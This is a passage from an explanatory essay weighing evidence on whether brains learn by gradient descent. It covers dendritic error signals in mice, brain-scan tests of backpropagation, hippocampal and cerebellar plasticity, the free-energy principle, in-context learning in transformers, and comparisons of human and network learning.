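Francioni and colleagues have a partial answer. Their measure is uncorrelated with the size of the event near the cell body, and the result held when they looked only at neurons that were equally active whether the error was rising or falling. The signs of the signals also predicted how the neurons' activity changed over the two weeks. But they leave open how much the signals serve moment-to-moment processing and how much they change synapses, and the abstract of the *Nature* version still calls the signals "putative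 teaching signals". *Apical amplification*, a 2021 article on the upper dendrites, had already raised the general objection that input there also amplifies selected signals during ordinary perception, and that evidence that this input guides learning doesn't by itself suggest backpropagation.

The dendritic signals followed whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was, which fits ordinary backpropagation poorly. Suppose the pattern turns away from the target at the same speed twice, once from 60 degrees off and once from 15. The error is four times as large the first time, so backpropagation would produce a much stronger signal. A signal that follows the change in error would be the same both times.

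The opposite signals also appeared in neighbouring neurons that did not control the screen but whose activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons. Backpropagation could produce this pattern if the neighbours influenced the controlling neurons, but an input shared by the neighbours and the controlling neurons could also produce it.

#### Why target learning fits as well

Target learning, which gives neurons a target activity instead of an error, predicts the same signs as backpropagation. Suppose the pattern's position is a − b, where a is the activity of the P+ neurons and b that of the P− neurons. If a is 4 and b is 3, the position is 1. If the target position is 3, the squared error has a slope of −4 for a and +4 for b, so gradient descent raises a and lowers b. Target learning uses target activities that give the right position, for example a = 5 and b = 2, so it also raises a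 and lowers b. The settling process that Song and colleagues favour would change a and b in the same directions.

The two theories do predict signals of different sizes, as they did in the small network. If the experimenters doubled every neuron's effect on the pattern and the feedback adjusted to the new formula, the signals for the same remaining error would double under backpropagation and halve under target learning. Francioni and colleagues agree that a version of target propagation could explain their data, and suggest that experiments with the same kind of interface could distinguish the algorithms.

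Some other evidence favours target learning. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a detailed model of a cortical neuron, which its developers checked against experiments on slices of mouse cortex. They used the model to predict what recordings from the visual cortex of living mice would show under each theory, and report that the recordings matched target learning better. The abstract gives no effect size, and the comparison depends on the neuron model being right. A related preprint, *Hierarchical Target Learning in the Mammalian Neocortex*, goes further, stating that this kind of learning "cannot be easily cast into the backpropagation algorithm". According to *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, experiments have shown that feedback from the cortex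 supplies target signals for learning in the hippocampus.

### Gradients and human brain scans

Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for backpropagation in the human brain. Their main model was DINOv3, a vision network that learns from images without labels. For each image, they calculated the activity in 12 layers and the gradients that backpropagation would send to those layers. They then tested how well a weighted sum of these numbers could predict a person's brain response to the same image. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the actual responses, on images they had not used to choose the weights.

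The brain data came from two existing datasets. In one, eight people each viewed up to 10,000 scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where brain activity changes but is slow. In the other, four other people viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows the timing of activity much better.

Raugel and colleagues reasoned that if the brain sends gradients backward through its visual areas, the model's gradients should predict brain responses, and should do so later than the model's activity does. They also expected the gradients to predict responses in the highest areas first and the lowest areas last.

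The first prediction held for DINOv3 and seven other models. The gradients improved predictions of brain activity even after the researchers accounted for the models' activity, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared.

The other two predictions failed. The model's activity followed the expected order. Its early layers best matched areas near the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and its later layers matched areas farther away. The correlation between an area's distance and the depth of its best-matching layer was 0.35. Each layer's gradients should match the same area as its activity, because that is where the synapses need to change, but the correlation for gradients was −0.27, which if anything reverses the order. In the MEG data, the scores for the model's activity peaked at around 0.079 in every layer, earlier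 for the early layers and later for the deep ones. The gradient scores for all 12 layers peaked at the same time as the score for the last layer's activity.

These correlations are weak, and the −0.27 only just reached statistical significance. Timing is the stronger part of the evidence. The MEG data had one sample every 33 milliseconds, which could hide short delays between areas, but they were good enough to show the order of the model's activity.

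A more serious problem is that looking at pictures may not involve much learning. The participants were adults looking at ordinary scenes and objects. In the fMRI sessions they had to say whether they had seen an image before, which requires memory for images but perhaps little change in the visual cortex. If the visual cortex was hardly learning, even a brain that used backpropagation might have shown no gradients in these sessions.

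The successful predictions are also weak evidence about how people learn. A gradient depends on the image, so it carries information about the image, such as how difficult it was for the network. A brain that responded to the same property would match the gradients without computing them.

The brain's objective may also differ from the model's. In the two-weight network, changing the right answer from 5 to 1 reverses every slope but leaves the activity unchanged. A brain could therefore share a model's activity and use backpropagation, yet have different gradients because it was learning something else. Testing eight models with various objectives makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

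Raugel and colleagues conclude that if the brain does use gradient-based learning, it doesn't show the order in space and time that backpropagation predicts. They don't claim to have ruled out such learning, and they point out that fMRI and MEG can't resolve the layers of the cortex or single synapses.

### Synapses in the hippocampus

Neither experiment measured a synapse. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) did measure synapses in the experiment O'Reilly relies on, reported in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*. Activity rose, fell or stayed the same within a fifth of a second. About half an hour later, synapses were 1.42 times as strong as before if activity had risen, and 0.73 times as strong if it had fallen. The two figures for steady activity, 1.12 and 1.09, were not reliably different from no change. Each result comes from 11 to 18 cells.

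Jang and colleagues consider this critical support for the idea that the neocortex learns by backpropagation. They set out to test the rule from equilibrium propagation, in which the change in a synapse depends on the product of the two neurons' activities later minus their product earlier. But they always raised or lowered both neurons' activities together, so the data don't show whether a synapse multiplies the two activities, as the rule requires, or responds to a change in only one of them. The slices also came from the hippocampus of mice less than three weeks old, not from the neocortex.

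The same connection, from hippocampal area CA3 to area CA1, can change in a very different way. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a review, describes plasticity that a single plateau can cause. A plateau is a long-lasting rise in calcium that starts in the far dendrites of the receiving neuron. It strengthens the synapses that were active around that time, even seconds before or after it. If a mouse runs along a track at 20 centimetres a second and a plateau occurs at the 100-centimetre mark, synapses that were active two seconds earlier, at 60 centimetres, can get stronger too.

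Hebb's rule doesn't describe this well, because the two neurons don't need to be active together and no repetition is needed. It also limits the argument about sleep made by the commenter under Davis's post, because hippocampal synapses can change substantially after one event, even if the cortex changes only in small repeated steps.

Whether such a change follows a gradient depends on what causes the plateau. The review lists strong input, reduced inhibition and permissive chemical signals as causes, for example when an animal explores a new place. If feedback also produced plateaus in the neurons that ought to be more active, the plateaus would act as a neuron-specific teaching signal. If novelty alone produced them, they would have no particular relation to the slope of any objective. In either case, the steps are large enough that they can overshoot.

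#### Different parts of one neuron

Synapses on the same neuron may not all follow the same learning rule. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes a study in which researchers recorded the voltage of dendrites in area CA3 while mice searched a virtual environment for water. When the water moved to a new place, dendrites near the cell body adjusted faster than those farther away. When the whole environment changed, the far dendrites adjusted first and the cell body adjusted later.

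A difference in speed could come from different rules or from one rule with different inputs. The clearest evidence for different rules in Mesa's account is an unpublished simulation of rat cortex by another group. To strengthen, synapses near the simulated neuron's cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with the neuron's own spikes, while synapses farther away could strengthen without any spike if enough were active at once. One neuroscientist cautioned that neurons in CA3 are so heavily interconnected that the apparent independence of the dendrites might come from the surrounding network.

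In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) found that after mice had learned to fear a sound, the upper dendrites of neurons in their auditory cortex responded to it more strongly, but the lower dendrites didn't. This shows where the response changed, but the same learning rule in both sets of dendrites could have produced the difference if only the upper ones received the relevant signal.

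### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best-known learning signal in the brain is dopamine. A common theory is that it carries a prediction error of the kind used in temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method. The error is

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward at that moment and V is the future reward that the animal expects. For example, a light comes on, then a tone sounds, then the animal gets juice with a value of 1. At first it expects nothing, so the juice gives a δ of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the tone's value rises to 0.1. The light's value stays at zero, because the tone was still worth nothing when it followed the light. On the next trial the tone gives a δ of 0.1, and the light's value rises to 0.01. With enough trials, both cues reach a value of 1 and the juice is no longer a surprise. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is −1.

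Dopamine neurons often respond to unexpected rewards, shift their response to an earlier cue as the animal learns, and fire less when an expected reward is missing.

Even if the theory is right, temporal-difference learning is not ordinary gradient descent. The correct value of both cues is 1, so gradient descent on the squared error of the two values would raise both on the first trial, but temporal-difference learning raises only the tone's. Its updates don't follow the ordinary gradient of any function. If they did, each value would have to affect the other's changes equally, but the tone's value affects how the light's value changes, while the light's value has no effect on how the tone's changes. The squared error does fall steadily here if the steps are small, so by the theorem Shoji and colleagues proved, the updates count as natural gradient descent under some metric, as any steady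 improvement does.

Neuroscientists also dispute what dopamine does. Its release varies with movement and with how new or important an event is, as well as with reward. Some researchers think it sets how fast an animal learns, not what it learns, and others think it helps an animal work backward from an important event to its cause. A prediction error determines both the sign and the size of an update. A signal that sets only the speed of learning would correspond to the step size in gradient descent, and something else would have to supply the direction.

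Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. In an article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Mark Harnett, who led the mouse experiment, calls learning from such signals inefficient because all the neurons and synapses basically get only one signal. Even so, Francioni and colleagues name dopamine as one possible source of the dendritic signals in the experiment, and cite earlier evidence that it affects learning with brain–computer interfaces.

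### Error signals in the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps correct movements. Its Purkinje cells each receive a great many weak inputs from parallel fibres and usually a single, very strong one from a climbing fibre. In the standard account, the climbing fibre fires when a movement goes wrong, and parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before become weaker. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning*, a 2019 article, argues that these signals can also indicate how large an error is.

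This resembles gradient descent in a single layer, where the slopes depend only on the output error and the activity arriving at each connection. A Purkinje cell could get the error from its climbing fibre and the activity from its parallel fibres. If different climbing fibres carry different errors, these signals are also neuron-specific, but they are not in the cortex, where Harnett claims the first evidence of such signals. The cerebellum could learn this way without solving the problem that backpropagation solves, because an error that arrives directly from outside doesn't have to pass backward through several layers.

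The rule is in dispute. Bouvier and colleagues proposed that a synapse weakens only if a spontaneous disturbance accompanies its input and an error follows. If only the disturbance or only the error occurs, the synapse strengthens or stays the same. This would be closer to learning from random variation and reward, because the disturbance would act as a trial and the error would indicate that it made things worse. According to the 2019 article, existing data on eye movements don't support the proposal.

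### Whether one brain runs one rule

The evidence suggests that there are several kinds of plasticity. Hippocampal synapses can respond to changes in activity within a fifth of a second or to a single event over several seconds. Purkinje cells have a dedicated error input, whereas many other neurons receive a broadcast signal. One rule might produce some of these differences under different conditions, but nobody has shown that one rule accounts for all of them.

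A brain with several learning rules could still be doing gradient descent. If every region changed its synapses in the direction that reduced one shared loss, the brain as a whole would be descending that loss, even if each region computed that direction differently. This would fit the claim that brains do a form of gradient descent, but not the commenter's stricter claim that the updates in people and in GPT are the same.

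The situation is different if each region has its own objective. Suppose one region changes w₁ to lower the product w₁w₂, while another changes w₂ to raise it. Each follows its own gradient exactly, but with very small steps the two weights circle zero forever, so together they don't descend any single objective. Evidence that one brain area follows a gradient therefore doesn't show that the whole brain does.

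### Inferring a learning rule from recordings

A more direct approach is to record a brain while it learns and infer which learning rule produced the changes. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is possible in principle in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*. They trained 1,056 artificial networks, each with one of four rules. Two, SGD with momentum and Adam, used exact backpropagation. The other two, feedback alignment and a newer method called information alignment, used separate feedback weights.

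During training they recorded summary statistics, such as the average and spread of each layer's weights and activity, and then trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from them. The best classifier was rarely wrong, and it did nearly as well on types of network it had not encountered. The classifiers mistook Adam and momentum SGD for each other more often than they did the two feedback methods. Adam and momentum SGD start from the same gradients and differ mainly in the size of their steps, so the statistics seem to reveal more about the direction of learning than about its speed.

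Measurements of a real brain would be noisy and cover only some of its neurons. Under these conditions, the weights became a poor guide to the learning rule, but the activity of several hundred units, recorded at widely spaced times during learning, still distinguished rules well. Recordings from a brain that isn't learning are less promising. Nayebi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the average responses of adult monkeys passively viewing images couldn't distinguish many kinds of rule. This is a further reason for caution about the brain scans that Raugel and colleagues used.

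A classifier of this kind can only choose among rules it has learned to recognise. Nayebi and colleagues left out pure Hebbian learning and random-variation rules because these couldn't train their large networks properly. The classifier also did worst when it was trained on networks that learned with labels and tested on networks that learned without them, and nobody knows which kind the brain resembles more. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, make the more basic objection that the classifier needs examples whose learning rule is already known, and no such examples exist for brains.

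Portes and colleagues start instead from what each rule predicts. In their proposed experiment, an animal learns to move a cursor through a brain–computer interface, and then the experimenters change the formula. Suppose the cursor used to depend equally on two neurons and now depends only on the first. If the cursor falls short, the outcome depends on how the brain assigns credit:

- If it sends errors back as though the old formula still applied, both neurons become more active.
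- If it learns from random variation and reward, only the first does, on average, because variation in the second no longer affects the reward.

The experimenters know the new formula, so they can calculate both predictions and compare them with how the neurons' activity changes. Portes and colleagues showed that this works in simulated networks with a plausible amount of data, but they have not tried it on an animal.

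The comparison has two weak points. If the brain learns the new formula perfectly, the two predictions become the same. And if the two neurons tend to vary together, random variation will raise the activity of both, because the second neuron's activity is then correlated with reward even though it doesn't cause it. The experimenters would have to measure this covariance and include it in the prediction. The covariance affects the direction of the update in the same way as a metric, much as the covariance of traits does in Lande's equation for natural selection.

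#### What a test would have to measure

The mouse experiment comes closest to the evidence needed, but it still falls short. The most obvious objective is the difference between P+ and P− activity. If changes in activity are measured by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, gradient ascent on that difference would raise P+ activity and lower P− activity by equal amounts. The mice instead lowered P− activity and left P+ activity roughly unchanged.

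Francioni and colleagues suggest that the mice were saving energy. The objective might then be a − b − c(a + b), where a is P+ activity, b is P− activity and c is the penalty per unit of activity. Its slopes are 1 − c for a and −1 − c for b. If c is 1, the slopes are 0 and −2, which fits what the mice did. But a metric that counts a change in P+ neurons as much larger than the same change in P− neurons would fit equally well without any energy penalty. Nobody would have chosen that metric in advance, because a random number generator had assigned the neurons to their groups. An energy penalty is a more natural idea, but the experimenters would have to measure it separately rather than adjust c to fit the result.

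The researchers also didn't measure how synapses changed. A P− neuron could become quieter because its excitatory synapses weakened, its inhibitory synapses strengthened, or neurons elsewhere sent it less input. Each of these would be a different update, at a different angle to the gradient. A direct test would measure the same synapses before and after learning and compare the changes with a gradient calculated from an objective and a metric that the experimenters fixed beforehand.

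It would also have to change the formula partway through. Francioni and colleagues kept every neuron in the same group for the whole experiment. If they had swapped P+ and P− after a week, the slopes would have reversed, and a brain that follows the gradient should then have reversed both the dendritic signals and the changes in its synapses.

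## Whether thinking is also gradient descent

Lasting changes in synapses can explain how a brain learns, but a brain also thinks, often within seconds. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head works out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them to get 408. Many neurons change how they fire during the calculation. Some synapses may change too, if the person remembers the answer later, but the calculation mostly relies on connections that years of practice have already set.

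The small network shows the same difference. When its input goes from 2 to 4, its hidden value goes from 1 to 2 and its output from 3 to 6, but its weights stay at 0.5 and 3. A step of gradient descent changes the weights, which alters the network's response to every later input. So evidence that synapses follow a gradient would not show that thinking does. To support that claim, researchers would have to identify a separate objective whose gradient the activities of neurons follow.

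Some thinking looks like gradient descent. To find the square root of 50, a person might try 7, which gives 49, then 7.1, which gives 50.41, then 7.07, which gives 49.98. Each guess moves in the direction that reduces the error. But in the multiplication, 340 and 68 are partial products to be added, not successive guesses at the answer, and 68 is further from 408 than 340 is. Anyone who claims that thought in general is gradient descent has to name an objective that steps like these also lower.

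### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed an objective of this kind. According to his free-energy principle, perception, action, learning and evolution all lower one quantity, called variational free energy, at different speeds. Frank describes the programme as an attempt to use this one quantity to explain how organisms keep their bodies in order, how brains perceive and learn, and how they choose actions.

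The principle assumes that a brain has a model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses, and a current belief about those causes. Free energy measures how badly the model and the belief account for what the brain senses. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula in two equivalent forms:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden cause, q is the brain's belief and p is its model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and E is an average weighted by q. In the first form, D measures how far the belief is from the best one the model allows, and −ln p(o) is the surprise, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. A brain usually couldn't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to sum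 over every possible cause. The second form avoids that sum. It is the belief's complexity (how far it has moved from what the brain expected beforehand) minus its accuracy (how well it predicts the observation).

Suppose a woman looks out in the morning and sees a wet street. Before looking, she thought there was a 30 percent chance that it had rained. In her model, the street is wet 90 percent of the time after rain and 20 percent of the time without rain, because a cleaning truck sometimes comes by.

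- *Before she updates her belief,* the free energy is 1.16.
- *Perception or thought* raises her belief in rain to 66 percent, the best value under her model. Free energy falls to 0.89, which is exactly the surprise.
- *Learning* changes the model. If she comes to expect a wet street on 40 percent of dry mornings, her belief settles at 49 percent and free energy falls to 0.60.

The change in belief can be gradient descent in the ordinary sense. At a belief of 30 percent, the slope of the free energy with respect to it is about −1.5, so gradient descent raises the belief until it reaches 66 percent, where the slope is zero. In *Neural Dynamics under Active Inference*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2021) propose that firing rates represent such probabilities and that the average voltages of groups of neurons represent the slope, which is a prediction error. Thinking would then follow a gradient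 without changing the strength of any synapse, much as the hidden value in a predictive coding network settles before the weights change.

*Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* attributes perception to changes in synaptic activity and learning to changes in synaptic strength. *Active Inference in Psychology and Psychiatry* extends this account to the growth of the brain's anatomy and the evolution of a species' traits. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* treats a genotype as a set of built-in expectations and an organism's life as an experiment that tests them. Selection then favours genotypes whose expectations suit the environment. *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* (Friston, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) treats evolution and development together in this way.

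This is the strongest case for including thought in the three-way claim, because it specifies the variables and an objective for each timescale. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* supports the link to selection by citing the match between the replicator equation and Bayesian updating.

But describing two processes with the same quantity doesn't show that they follow the same procedure. The woman's belief moves gradually along a slope, whereas selection makes the fitter of the existing genotypes more common. And when types compete as in rock-paper-scissors, selection follows no fixed objective. A supporter could reply that each type's rivals are part of its environment, so its free energy changes as they become more or less common. That may be fair, but it means the objective changes with the population.

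### Whether the principle fits everything

The principle's broad scope is also its main weakness. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025), which supports the principle, calls lowering free energy a physical necessity for any system that persists and stays distinguishable from its surroundings. A candle flame seems to qualify, because it keeps its shape for hours while wax and air pass through it. If the principle holds for flames as well as brains, it doesn't show that a brain works like a neural network in training.

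Whether one can name the objective beforehand, as required, depends on who supplies the model p. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, say that such systems "can be construed as" minimising free energy. If a theorist may watch what a system does and then choose a model under which it was lowering free energy, the principle fails that requirement. In the multiplication example, one can say that working out 68 lowered the person's uncertainty about the answer, but one could say something similar about any useful step.

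Friston and his colleagues accept part of this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and says that, as mathematics, it isn't falsifiable. The paper compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate the path of a particular ball. On this view, experiments test specific models of specific systems, and the general principle is a way to build those models. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that the principle's generality can't establish that thinking is gradient descent. Researchers would have to show that separately for each model of thinking.

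Researchers also dispute whether the mathematics covers as much as its supporters say. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley criticised the derivation for a class of simple linear systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that the critics found an ambiguity in earlier papers, but argue that the critics misread how surprise and free energy are related, especially their slopes and minima. This affects the claim about gradients because the two quantities are equal when the belief is the best one possible, but their slopes can differ elsewhere, so a system that descends one may not be descending the other.

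In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, researchers stimulated neurons growing in a dish with 32 signals from two hidden sources, each of which mostly drove a different half of the signals. Over repeated sessions, the estimated strengths of the connections came to reflect this arrangement, and their changes followed the gradient of free energy. Drugs that disturbed the balance of excitation and inhibition made the match worse. The researchers say they can in principle predict the learning that follows from the starting connection strengths.

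A prediction like that can fail, which answers the complaint that the principle excludes nothing. However, the researchers inferred the network's model from its own responses, so the test is only as strong as the predictions for sessions they hadn't used to infer it. They predicted synaptic change, so the experiment supports the case that some neurons learn by following a gradient but provides little evidence about thought.

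### A gradient step inside a transformer

Language models are a better place to test the idea, because researchers can read all their weights and activations. In-context learning also gives them something like the split between thinking and learning. According to *Brain-AI convergence*, a prompt changes a GPT model's behaviour as if training had adjusted its weights. If this is gradient descent, at least one system does it through its activations alone.

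von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how this could work. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, contains attention layers, in which tokens exchange information. The layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, then adds the other token's value in proportion to that score. Standard models also convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues left it out of their construction.

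Suppose a prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks about 3. One way to answer is to fit a rule y = wx by gradient descent, starting from w = 0:

1. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = −5.
2. With a step size of 0.2, w rises to 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3.

An attention layer can get the same number without computing w. Let the keys be the example inputs, the values the example answers, and the query 3:

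1. The examples contribute 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 and 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which add up to 30.
2. Multiplying by the step size over the number of examples, 0.2/2 = 0.1, gives 3.

The layer also subtracts the new rule's prediction from each example's answer, leaving 1 and 2. A second layer does the same with these remainders and adds 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. A second step of gradient descent would raise w to 1.5, which also gives a prediction of 4.5. With more layers, the prediction approaches the correct answer of 6.

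Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on many random problems, each with ten examples, to see whether it would find this solution by itself. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the ones they had set by hand, and the average of the two sets worked as well as either. Gradient descent with a fixed step size overshoots on inputs larger than any in training, and when they tested the trained layer on such inputs, its errors grew as much as gradient descent's.

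This is unusually good evidence for an identity claim because it specifies the variables, objective and step size, and the match holds when the problem changes. But it covers a very simple model. Transformers with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was weaker with softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression problems.

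*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a later theorem by Ahn and colleagues showing that in this kind of setting the best possible transformer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning that it multiplies the gradient by a matrix. If the matrix is positive definite, this is natural gradient descent.

### What ordinary language models do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these results show a transformer can learn in context by gradient descent, but don't show that a language model does so after training on ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their transformers only on regression problems, in a fixed format of examples followed by a question, which is not how anyone trains a commercial language model.

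Shen and colleagues also think the hand-built weights look nothing like those of a real model. In LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the tables that produce keys and queries would have to be zero, but the real tables have far fewer entries even close to zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, so a fixed weight would be right for only one prompt length. While another model, GPT-J, was being trained, its weights kept changing but its in-context learning stayed at about the same level, so the ability can't depend on one exact set of weights.

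These points count strongly against the particular construction but less against the general idea. Von Oswald and colleagues note that many other sets of weights perform the same calculation, because the result depends only on certain products of the tables. A real model might also spread the calculation over many layers.

The argument from the order of examples is harder to answer. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, often give different answers when someone rearranges the examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that in-context learning isn't gradient descent on the whole set.

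In-context learning could still be a version of gradient descent that uses one example at a time. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 2, which no rule of the form y = wx fits exactly. With a step size of 0.1, taking them in this order moves w from 0 to 0.52, and the reverse order moves it to 0.56. Shen and colleagues tested this possibility by giving LLaMA eight news articles with topic labels in its prompt, in ten different orders. Its answers varied more with the order than those of a copy trained on the same examples with SGD or Adam.

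Shen and colleagues also compared the model's ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning with those after training on the same examples. The lists overlapped more between two orderings of the same prompt than between the two methods. Training on eight examples gave 42 percent accuracy on the news articles, and reaching 69 percent took 512 examples. In-context learning could roughly match that with only a few. They suggest that the model uses the examples partly to recognise a task it has already learned.

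The weight w in the example above isn't one of the transformer's stored weights, and nobody knows where a large model would keep such an implicit rule. Trying every possible subset of weights would have taken too much computation, so Shen and colleagues trained either the whole model or one table in a single layer, leaving most subsets untested. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

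Later work hasn't settled whether thinking is also gradient descent. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) casts doubt on whether plain attention is suited to in-context learning in general tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent that compares examples through a similarity function. *Linguistics and human brain*, a July 2026 review, finds little direct evidence on whether in-context learning and rapid human reasoning share a mechanism.

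#### Copying or gradient descent

One transformer that researchers traced in detail seems to do something much simpler. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained small transformers on sequences of images and labels, with each label three places after its image. At the end of the sequence, one image appeared again and the model had to give its label. The first attention layer attached information about each image to its label. The second found the label with information about the repeated image and copied it. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

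Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that looking up a label can be a special case of gradient descent. Suppose the codes for two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their labels are 5 and 8. One gradient step from zero, with a suitable step size, sets the two weights of a linear rule to 5 and 8. The rule then returns 8 for the second image, just as a lookup would. If the second image's code is instead (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with the first, and the same gradient step gives a rule that returns 11 for the second image, while a lookup still returns 8.

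The two descriptions make the same predictions for images that don't overlap, so an experiment has to use overlapping images to tell the descriptions apart. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield coded their images as random lists of numbers, which barely overlap if the lists are long. Their test could show that the model looks up labels, but it wasn't meant to distinguish a lookup from a gradient step.

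Researchers can rerun a language model and inspect every number in it, yet they still disagree about whether it does gradient descent in context. The same claim about human thought is much harder to prove. A theory of how neurons could follow a gradient is roughly comparable to the weights von Oswald and colleagues built by hand before they trained anything. Both show only that a system could work this way. It takes further evidence to show that a system with the right architecture comes to work this way, and still more to show that it does so under ordinary conditions. At both stages, the evidence has to come from cases where a rival procedure would give a different result.

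### People and networks on the same tasks

Behaviour is easier to compare than mechanism. People generally learn from less data than networks do. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would need almost fourteen years to hear 100 million, and most language models train on far more than that. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers compete to train language models on fewer than 100 million words.

But the amount of data a learner needs depends on both what it starts with and how it updates. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) used gradient descent to train networks that sorted 64 items into two categories. A network that started from random weights couldn't learn from a few examples, even when a simple rule separated the categories. A network that had already practised on many similar problems could learn from a few examples with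 its weights frozen. Quick learning is therefore compatible with slow gradient descent in the synapses, if the quick learning happens in neural activity.

People also resemble transformers in how repetition affects them. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave their task to 530 people, in a version with seven images and seven numbers in a ring. The right answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the matching image. A learner could work out this rule or simply memorise the number that went with each image. In some groups all the images were equally common, while in others a few dominated, in the most extreme case one image in 92 percent of trials. Afterwards, the researchers tested people on new images, which required the rule, and on old images without the useful context, which required memory:

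| Training | New images (rule) | Old images (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| People, all images equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, one image dominant | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, all images equally common | about 100% | chance |
| Transformers, one image dominant | about 10% | near 100% |

The switch from rule to memory came at about the same degree of repetition in people and transformers. When half of the trials used varied images and half used repeated ones, 34 percent of people and 62 percent of transformers learned both strategies.

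In a further experiment, people viewed a blurred screen through a small clear window that they moved with the mouse. Those who had trained on varied images usually went to the matching image and then to its number, which resembles the transformer's search and copy. But although both can reach the same answers, the transformer links every image with its label at once, whereas people linked only the one they needed.

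#### Order of practice

People and transformers stopped behaving alike when the researchers changed the order of training. People who saw varied images first and repeated ones later learned the rule better than people who saw them in the opposite order, and memorised the repeated images just as well. Transformers gained nothing from either order, and they lost the first strategy they learned while learning the second.

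Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy et al., 2022) starts from the finding that people learn several tasks better one after another than mixed together, whereas standard networks learn them better mixed. To reproduce the human pattern, the researchers added to SGD units that keep signalling the previous task for a while and a Hebbian step that links each task to the neurons relevant to it. If the human brain does something similar, ordinary SGD would describe only part of its learning.

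Russin and colleagues offer an explanation that keeps the same rule for updating the weights. In an earlier experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour setting one coordinate and species the other. They saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. When related examples came together, 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random. A network that learned only through its weights did worse when related examples came together, because learning each group overwrote what it had learned from the one before. After practice on many such problems, a network could learn the grid's rule in context, and it then did better when related examples came together, as people had.

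The same kind of network reproduced the opposite effect in the category task, where people do better with a random order when no simple rule separates the categories. In-context learning fails there, so the network makes more errors. Those errors cause larger changes in its weights, and learning through weight changes works better when the examples are mixed. The account is attractive because one system produces both patterns. But the result is a less independent test than it seems, because Russin and colleagues got the advantage for grouped examples by having the network practise on grouped examples.

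#### Forgetting old tasks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested the common belief that people keep old skills much better than networks do. They studied 305 people and paired each with a small network that received the same trials in the same order. The learners had to remember where six plants grew on a circular planet in summer and in winter. In the first task, every plant's winter position was a fixed angle from its summer position. The second task used six new plants, and its angle either stayed the same or differed from the first task's angle by 30 or 180 degrees. The learners then returned to the first task, without feedback about winter positions.

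In both people and networks, a similar second task was easier to start but interfered more with the first. After a 30-degree shift, the networks applied the new angle to the old plants, but after a 180-degree shift they went back to the old angle without trouble. The networks reused the same internal dimensions for the two similar tasks and formed separate ones for the very different tasks. People showed the same pattern, although less completely. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports interference in both people and networks when tasks are similar but not identical.

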